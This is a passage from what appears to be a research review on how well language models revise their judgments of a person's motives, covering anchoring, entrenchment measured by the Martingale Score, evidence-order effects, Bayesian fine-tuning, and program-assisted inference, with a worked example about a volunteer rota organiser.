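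The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If Gemma were using the visible answer as information, another model's answer should have influenced it more than its own, because the other model might have information that Gemma lacks. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

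One model can therefore be both stubborn and too easily moved. Seeing its own answer makes it more confident before any evidence arrives, and it then loses too much confidence when contradicted. Suppose that stating a favourable opinion of Ruth adds 1.5 to a model's log-odds, and that the model gives each self-serving choice she makes twice its proper weight. Starting from 95% confidence in that opinion, the model would seem stubborn after one such choice, at 90% when Bayes' rule gives 86%. It would then seem too easily moved, falling to 51% after two choices and 10% after three, when Bayes' rule gives 68% and 41%.

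These sizes are invented, but the experiment suggests how an early judgment of someone's motives would affect a model's later ones. A model that has already called Ruth kind should be harder to persuade than one that reads the same rotas and gives its opinion only at the end. It should also change its view too much when a user simply objects that she is selfish. A rota may have less effect than an objection because it doesn't openly contradict the model, and the model has to work out what it implies.

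Newer models do not all become more confident when they build on their own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) had three models do this over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions, while that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. On factual and technical questions, confidence could hardly rise because it was already between 98% and 100%. Questions about motives are open-ended, so the drop in Claude's confidence may be more relevant to them than the factual and technical results.

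### Irrelevant numbers and earlier scores

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models resist anchors, as Jhang (2026) describes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Huang and colleagues found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible, and Takenami and colleagues found the same for reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models remained susceptible, even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

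Jhang's own experiment uses 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each question, the prompt gives a number that is either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. Some prompts attribute it to a random-number generator and others to a reliable source. The effect of the number is

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number ÷ estimate after low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number)

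The index is 0 if the number has no effect on the model's estimates and 1 if the estimates change in full proportion to it. Comparing the index for random numbers with the index for the reliable source shows whether the model's estimates depend on where a number comes from, as a Bayesian observer's would.

With random numbers as anchors, the small model Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen's estimates after seeing the high number were about 2.15 times its estimates after seeing the low one. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Jhang requested five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen's index fell to 0.34, but the index for gpt-oss rose to 0.20.

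These results favour the view that stronger models resist anchors, but an anchor adds nothing useful when a model has already memorised the answer. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had memorised so many of the answers that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. No model has memorised Ruth's motives, so a model that resists anchors on factual questions might still be influenced by them when judging her.

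A model's confidence seems to affect its resistance to anchors more than its accuracy does. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while unsure models were swayed even when they were accurate. An observer who mistook the anchor for evidence would behave the same way, since evidence has less effect on a firm belief. Resistance to an anchor therefore doesn't show that a belief is justified. A model given only one paragraph about someone should be more susceptible to anchors, if its confidence reflects how little information it has.

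Owusu and colleagues looked for the source of the anchoring effect inside four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, each preceded by a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a number. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. Low numbers lowered all four models' average estimates and high numbers raised them. The shift was largest in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, where high numbers moved the estimate by 20% of the range of options, or about 7 days for a question with options from 15 to 49 days.

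They then ranked the connections between the models' components by how much they contributed to the effect. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high numbers, and the connections found with one kind of number accounted for the effect of the other almost as well. The same mechanism thus seems to produce most of the effect in both directions. Pretrained and instruction-trained versions of a model shared nearly as many of these connections, but a small set found in one version sometimes accounted for little of the effect in the other. A correction that works on a pretrained model might therefore fail on the assistant built from it.

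Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured anchoring in six older and smaller models, using the probabilities they gave to every percentage from 0 to 100. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size differed greatly between models.

An earlier verdict can act as an anchor too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below the pass mark of 4. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Larger models were not consistently less affected, although among the Llama models, the 3B version's grades fell by 0.25 while the 8B and 70B versions' barely changed.

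The judges were not told that the scores were random, so giving them some weight was reasonable. But a judge that treated an earlier score as evidence should react more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 switched almost completely from grades of 5 to grades in the 4s when it was shown any earlier score, and the value of that score made almost no difference. On a summary, however, its grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

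Labels had a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify 222 commercial messages that another model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. A note in a personnel file saying that an earlier reader thought Ruth was selfish might be just as hard for a model to overrule. Such a note could also be real evidence, so a test on motives would have to tell the model how the earlier reader reached that view.

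### The Martingale Score

By the martingale property, a Bayesian observer's revisions are unpredictable, so researchers can look for entrenchment without computing a posterior, by checking whether a model's revisions are unpredictable too. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, record a model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line:

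revision = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and its expected value is zero for a Bayesian observer. A positive score means the model tends to move further towards the side it already favours. For example, if M is 0.1 and the model starts at 80% on one question and 40% on another, its revision will on average be 4 percentage points higher on the first question than on the second.

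He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events, predicted whether a conference would accept a paper given its abstract and reviews, and assessed contested opinions from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people invite others to argue against their views. GPT-4o estimated how strongly each step of the reasoning expressed a belief. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and kind of question had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions.

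These scores apply to a single step of reasoning, so their effects accumulate. With a score of 0.1 per step, a gap of 10 points between two beliefs grows to 16 points after five steps. Instructions to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, the score was negative in 12 of 18 cases, but never significantly different from zero.

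He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate where the score was further from zero, but they did not find this for the decisions about papers. The forecast result is evidence against a harmless explanation of positive scores, in which a model starts with cautious wording and ends with the firmer view that its evidence had supported all along. That should not make its forecasts less accurate.

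A positive Martingale Score can also come from conservatism. Suppose an observer judges many organisers, half of them kind and half self-interested, and gives each of their choices half its proper weight. When an organiser passes up the good shift, the observer's belief that she is kind rises from 50% to 63.4%, while Bayes' rule gives 75%. Because she is more likely to be kind than the observer thinks, the next rota raises the belief again on average, to 65.6%. For organisers who took the good shift, the belief falls by the same amounts. The observer always revises in the right direction but has a score of 0.17.

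He and colleagues also gave the models no new facts during reasoning, so the experiment shows what happens when a model thinks longer about the same information. The scores were highest for contested opinions, which resemble judgments of motive more than forecasts do. If a user asks a model to think again about Ruth, its first opinion may well become firmer. The result is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to new information, such as another rota.

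### When new data arrive

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite of entrenchment when models received new data. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments. In one task, the models searched for the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction, trying five at a time for ten rounds and seeing the results after each round. The models knew enough chemistry to start with real expectations.

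GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to belong to the best combination. The Martingale Score was negative at every step, meaning that high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if each batch of results had too much influence. A second measure compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose. For a Bayesian observer, the two are equal on average. An observer who keeps swinging between 20% and 80% moves a great deal but never becomes more certain. The models' beliefs also moved too much by this measure.

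The models' first revision was about three times as large as later ones, which were closer to what Bayes' rule allows. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overwrote most of their prior at the first step and that entrenchment cannot explain their behaviour. A Bayesian observer with a vague prior would also make a large first revision, so its size alone does not show over-reaction. The evidence of over-reaction is that the models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell. The models also over-reacted when everyday words such as "car" and "animal" replaced the chemical terms, which left the models with no relevant prior.

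Errors in measuring beliefs can produce a negative score by themselves. If one reading happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have dropped. For a simulated Bayesian observer with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035. Akke and colleagues corrected it by using the belief from one round earlier:

corrected score = covariance(revision, earlier belief) ÷ covariance(starting belief, earlier belief)

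An error in the earlier reading does not affect the revision, so it no longer distorts the result. The simulated observer's score rose to 0.002, but the models' scores stayed negative. Noise lowers the ordinary score, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. Those scores would probably have been higher without noise.

The two studies can both be right, because their models were responding to different things. The models in He and colleagues' study grew more convinced after reading their own reasoning, while those in the laboratory tasks over-reacted to new results. Gemma showed both tendencies in the latitude experiment.

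A story in which Ruth draws up a new rota every week is more like the laboratory task, so a model's good opinion of her might collapse after one or two self-serving choices. But a model could explain away a self-serving rota, because it is only indirect evidence of how kind Ruth is, whereas a laboratory result directly measures what the model has to find.

### Strong evidence before weak

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judgments about a person, using transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In one case, George Gowens was accused of forcibly taking a one-pound banknote from Ann Griffiths. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the testimony into pieces and rated how strongly each supported or contradicted guilt. Six models then acted as the court, receiving the evidence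 over three rounds and deciding after each whether to convict. The most incriminating evidence came first in one condition and last in the other.

One court saw the strongest evidence first and the other saw it last, so their verdicts should have differed after the first round. Told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants when the strongest evidence came first and 22% when it came last. By the third round, both courts had seen all the evidence, so the order should no longer have mattered. But Cheng and colleagues found that models of every size still convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

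Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that conflicts with their first conclusion. Such a bias would explain the higher conviction rate, and it fits the finding that Llama 3.1 70B retained an opponent's first moves better than those in the middle of a game. The bias does not explain the sharp fall, since a court that discounted weak evidence would change little in response to it.

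The fall in the probability of guilt is correct if the later evidence favours the defendant, but not if it only supports guilt less strongly than the earlier evidence. Suppose one piece of testimony multiplies the odds of guilt by 9 and a weaker, independent piece multiplies them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian court would be at 90% after the first piece and 93% after both. A court that averaged their log-odds contributions instead of adding them would fall to 79%. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because it gives the same final answer in either order.

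A conviction is a decision rather than a probability, so a small change in belief near the threshold can reverse it. The verdict also depends mainly on what Gowens did, and only partly on why. But if models do average evidence about motives, they will misjudge Ruth. A model told that she once gave up her holiday to cover for a sick colleague, and that she also makes the tea, would rate her as less kind than if it had been told only about the holiday.

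## Training and added inference procedures

A successful repair helps show what was wrong. If a language model judges Ruth correctly once a program does the multiplication, its estimates of what each choice reveals were sound, but it had combined them incorrectly. Longer reasoning and code largely solve that problem when the prompt supplies the likelihoods. For cases where it doesn't, researchers have tried further training and a separate procedure that does the updating. They have tested these repairs on preferences and goals more than on motives.

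### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on their flight task, training them further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 simulated users. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user later chose. In the other, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with no information about the user and is often wrong in the early rounds. The researchers did not give the models the users' preferences in either set.

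The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B recommended the right option in the final round. Its training covered only flights, so the other two rows test whether the skill transfers.

| Task | Untrained | Taught correct answers | Taught Bayesian guesses | Upper comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
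| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did best on all three tasks after learning from the guesses. The shopping result is the most relevant to motives because nobody can list every preference a shopper might have or every reason someone might take a shift.

Models learn more from the Bayesian Assistant's wrong guesses than from right answers, as the earlier example of the user who strongly prefers early departures helps explain. That user has so far chosen one short, cheap flight. From the next set, the Bayesian Assistant recommends the four-hour evening flight, which is the best choice given the user's one choice so far. The user takes the 16-hour morning flight, a choice that fits only 93 of the 265 remaining profiles (35%). A model trained on the correct answer learns to recommend the morning flight, although the conversation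 gives no good reason to.

With enough users, such accidents would average out, and a model could learn Bayesian prediction from correct answers alone, as the theory of in-context learning suggests. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses have much less of this noise because they depend only on the evidence in the conversation. Noise may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more examples.

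Not just any errors in the training data would help. When the assistant gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise, Gemma reached only 45%.

Bayesian teaching improved Gemma's reports of the user's preferences much more than Qwen's. Gemma's ratings of those preferences led to the right flight 72% of the time after training, up from 48%. The figure for Qwen's ratings rose only from 34% to 36%, although the accuracy of its own recommendations rose from 37% to 68%. A model like Qwen could learn to predict Ruth's next rota well and still give the same poor account of her motives when asked.

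When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the preferences, its ratings led to the right flight 79% of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both tasks raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 78% and left that of its ratings at 79%. Inferring what someone wants and acting on that inference seem to be partly separate skills, and a model may need practice in each.

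The fine-tuned models still fell short when evidence was strong. Among choices that gave the Bayesian Assistant little information, the models learned more from the more informative ones, as they should, but this relationship disappeared among the most informative choices.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian

A model can imitate a Bayesian's recommendations without reasoning like one. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore set four requirements and tested Qiu and colleagues' models against them. A model must recommend what a Bayesian would, represent the beliefs a Bayesian would hold, use those beliefs, and turn them into a choice as Bayesian decision theory prescribes.

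| Requirement | Gemma, taught correct answers | Gemma, taught Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends as a Bayesian would | Met | Met |
| Represents Bayesian beliefs | Met | Met |
| Uses those beliefs | Not met | Partly met |
| Turns them into choices correctly | Not met | Partly met |

The untrained Gemma met none of them.

The Bayes-taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of final rounds and the answer-taught model in 69%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. The Bayes-taught model's errors were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-taught model.

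Tsvilodub and colleagues used their linear probes to decode the beliefs the models represented, and measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs and the decoded ones. For the belief held before the fifth round, the error was 0.25 for the Bayes-taught model and 0.40 for the answer-taught one. A probe that gave every preference value the same probability would have had an error of between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

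A model may represent a belief without using it, so the researchers next changed the belief directly. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user wanted, for example, cheap flights. They then mixed this average into the model's activations after the fourth round and checked its next recommendation. Like the steering of Gemma's motive ratings, this changed the model's view without new evidence, but here the researchers could use the Bayesian Assistant to determine what the new view implied.

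The score is the average of two rates: how often the model switched to the right flight when it should have, and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have. A model that never switched would score 50%. The Bayes-taught model scored 77%. The answer-taught model scored 52%, or 54% in the breakdown by feature, so the new belief hardly affected it. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers chose where to intervene by testing the Bayes-taught model. When that model failed, it was mostly by keeping a recommendation it should have changed. It changed its recommendation in 66% of the cases that required the smallest changes of belief and in 88% of those that required the largest.

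Swapping beliefs between the models helps separate how good the beliefs are from how well each model uses them. The answer-taught model's score rose from 52% to 61% when it used the Bayes-taught model's beliefs, while the Bayes-taught model's score fell from 77% to 61% when it used the answer-taught model's beliefs. The better beliefs helped the answer-taught model, but it still made less use of them than the Bayes-taught model did.

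For the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the Bayesian Assistant's exact decision rule to the beliefs that the probes had decoded. For the Bayes-taught model, the resulting recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 86% of the time, only 2 percentage points more than the model's own recommendations did. The researchers call this model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, meaning that it chooses about as well as it could given what it believes about the user. Those beliefs may still be wrong, and most of the remaining error seems to come from them. For the answer-taught model, the exact rule raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so this model had inferred more about the user than its recommendations showed.

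The description fits Gemma and Llama better than Qwen. Injecting beliefs had the largest effect on Gemma, a smaller one on Llama and almost none on Qwen. The exact rule also scored 7 points higher than the Bayes-taught Qwen, so Qwen left more of its own beliefs unused.

A further experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues suggests that the Bayes-taught Gemma does not keep a running opinion of the user. They blocked some of the connections through which the model uses earlier text. When each round could draw only on the feedback from the round before, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When the final round could draw directly on all the earlier choices, agreement fell only to 68%. The model seems to form much of its judgment at the end, from the whole record. If models judge motives in the same way, a model reading about Ruth has no earlier judgment of her to defend unless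 it has written one down.

### People the model has read about

The Bayesian Assistant has a uniform prior, and every user profile was equally common in the training conversations. The tuned models may therefore have learned to weigh choices properly, to drop their expectations about travellers, or both.

Before training, Gemma did worse with users whose preferences were far from its prior. This difference disappeared after either kind of training, but Qiu and colleagues measured distance from each model's own prior, which the training could have changed. Another result suggests that Gemma lost some useful expectations in training. With preferences that real people had stated, the untrained Gemma was the most accurate before seeing any choices, but the Bayes-taught Gemma overtook it after they had seen some.

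That trade-off is a good one for a stranger booking a flight, but it might not be for Ruth. If the observer has good reason to be 95% sure that she acts for others, one self-serving choice with a likelihood ratio of 3 should lower that to 86%. A model that had learned to start everyone at even odds would estimate 25% after the same choice.

The people in the training conversations had no names, professions or histories. A model learns much more about nurses, landlords and well-known politicians from text than it does about an anonymous traveller, and the flight results don't show how a tuned model would use that knowledge. It might combine the knowledge with the new evidence correctly, ignore it, or fall back on it as soon as the prompt mentioned a profession. Qiu and colleagues also tried Bayesian teachers with other priors. Gemma reached 71% when the teacher started from Gemma's own prior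 and 66% when the teacher started from the opposite one. But each of these teachers started with the same prior for every user. To learn when a strong prior is justified, a model would need a teacher whose prior depended on a description of the person.

### Letting a program do the updating

The other fix leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP, in which a language model supplies the hypotheses and likelihoods and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule.

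In the main test, a man is looking for lunch in a building with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. He can see the Chinese restaurant from the start, but has to walk further to find out whether the others are open. He walks past the Chinese restaurant until he can see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, he probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it was open, a strong preference of any kind would not easily explain his route.

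GPT-4o first writes 20 hypotheses about the man's tastes, which all start with the same probability. Before each move, the system gives the model the man's location and what he can see. For each hypothesis in turn, it then prompts the model to estimate how likely each possible move would be if that hypothesis were true. After the man moves, the system multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of that move under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities become the priors for the next move.

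For example, in a version with three hypotheses, suppose people make a move that suits their tastes with 90% probability and one that doesn't with 5% probability.

| His favourite, then his second choice | At the start | After he passes the Chinese restaurant | After he turns back, Japanese closed | After he turns back, Japanese open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, then either | 33% | 3% | 5% | 33% |
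| Japanese, then Chinese | 33% | 49% | 90% | 33% |
| Japanese, then Mexican | 33% | 49% | 5% | 33% |

The moves are the same in the last two columns, but the conclusions differ because the likelihoods depend on what he could see.

When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly, and 11.9% when a single prompt asked it to reason through the same steps. Two other prompting methods raised the probability the model gave to the man preferring Chinese food, which he ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

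Gelpí and colleagues then varied how much of the work the language model did. They compared the answers for ten routes with those of an exact Bayesian model, which assumed that people almost always take the most efficient route to the food they want. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | Program applies Bayes' rule | Model applies it to its own likelihoods | One prompt for all the steps | Asked directly |
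|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o did not need the program because it could do the arithmetic itself. It could also judge how likely each move was, but it did so separately for every hypothesis only when the system prompted it to. GPT-3.5 had the same problem and also failed at the arithmetic. LAIP's probabilities were also much closer to the exact ones than GPT-4o's direct answers were, which matters because a high correlation alone would not show that the revisions were the right size.

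Another example is closer to motives. Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Alice chooses Thai food once. The other three times she eats something plainer because of what is available, where she is or how ill she feels. Asked directly, the model put a combined 62% on the hypotheses that Alice likes comfort food, simple home cooking or cheap meals. LAIP put 37% on Thai or Indian food, both of which Alice likes, compared with 5% when the model was asked directly. The direct answer resembles the error that Jones and Harris attributed to their readers, who took too little account of the circumstances. LAIP avoided this error by estimating what someone with each preference would have eaten in that situation.

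Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, leave even less of the inference to the language model. The language model translates a description and pictures of a scene into a formal model of the surroundings and of a person who acts sensibly in them. A separate engine then works out how such a person would behave under each goal and applies Bayes' rule. In one test, the system inferred which food a student wanted from his path between food trucks. Its answers correlated with human judgments at 0.75. When the language model drew the conclusion itself from the same formal model, the correlation was 0.19, about the same as without the formal model. The researchers compared their system with people and not with a computed posterior, so these figures do not show that its revisions were the right size.

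The language models in these systems are older than the reasoning models that solved the protein task almost perfectly, so adding an external program probably improves results less now. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched Ying and colleagues' system on most of their puzzles about doors and keys, but not on the food-truck tasks.

### Hypotheses in words

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought-tracing, a method that doesn't need a formal model of the surroundings. Such a model is much harder to write for a volunteer clinic than for a maze. Thought-tracing follows a story sentence by sentence and keeps four hypotheses in plain language about what a character is thinking. After each action, the language model rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis, from "very likely" (around 90%) to "very unlikely"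 (below 10%). The system turns these ratings into weights. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones.

In the published formula, the weights depend only on the latest action. After three self-serving choices, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, two hypotheses about Ruth would have weights of 3 to 1, whereas Bayes' rule would shift the odds by a factor of 27. Earlier evidence can still count, because the model has the whole story as input when it rewrites each hypothesis, but that evidence does not add up as log-odds do.

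Thought-tracing helped models track what characters believed. It raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 76% on a set of stories in which people may not know that an object has moved. But all four models that Kim and colleagues tested did worse with it on questions about which object a person was searching for. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 37.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 42.9% to 27.6%. Gelpí and colleagues used a larger set of goal questions from the same benchmark and reported that GPT-4 scored 67.5% with LAIP and 34% alone, while people scored 74%.

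The models made errors on these questions because they often proposed that a character's goal was an object the character had repeatedly come across and left in place. Someone who wanted the object would have picked it up. Weighting the hypotheses cannot correct this mistake if all four contain it. Setting the weights equal lowered scores by up to 9 percentage points, while omitting the step that infers what the character can see lowered them by up to 21.

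Other systems divide the work in the same way but use different kinds of hypothesis. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that infers what its human partner is trying to build. A language model predicts what the partner would do for each possible goal, then judges how well the predictions match what the partner did. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the hypotheses are short computer programs that reproduce a person's behaviour. Such a program could predict Ruth's rotas perfectly without representing any reason for them.

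### Motives that nobody proposed

Suppose a system includes two possible motives for Ruth, concern for others with a prior probability of 95% and self-interest with 5%. As before, a self-interested organiser takes the good shift 75% of the time and one who acts for others takes it 25% of the time. Ruth takes it ten weeks in a row. The program applies Bayes' rule correctly and calculates a 99.97% probability that she is self-interested.

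In fact, the clinic requires its most experienced volunteer to work that shift, and Ruth is following the rule. A dutiful organiser would take it 95% of the time. If the language model had given duty a prior of only 1%, lowering the prior for concern from 95% to 94%, duty would have reached 68% after the ten weeks and self-interest 32%. Because the model left duty out, it cannot infer that motive from any number of rotas. Including duty would not have been enough if the model had no information about the rule and estimated that a dutiful organiser takes the shift 25% of the time, because duty would then have lost probability as fast as concern for others did.

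Ten good shifts in a row have a probability of only 5.6% even for a self-interested organiser, which suggests that the list is missing a hypothesis. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 hides this low figure, but a system could record it and ask the language model for more hypotheses. Gelpí and colleagues propose a similar system that drops improbable hypotheses and revises the rest as evidence arrives. They also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped or biased hypotheses, which the updating could then entrench.

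The prior a language model learns from text still matters when a program does the updating, because it affects which motives the program considers. Gemma's open-ended explanations of why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues almost never mentioned a wish to harm them unless the story gave him a grudge. A system that took its hypotheses from such explanations might never consider malice.

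Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never choose a flight they like less, so a single careless choice can make it permanently rule out a user's true preferences. This likelihood is mistaken for real people, who often choose against their stated preferences. With real users, language models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses were more accurate than the Assistant itself.
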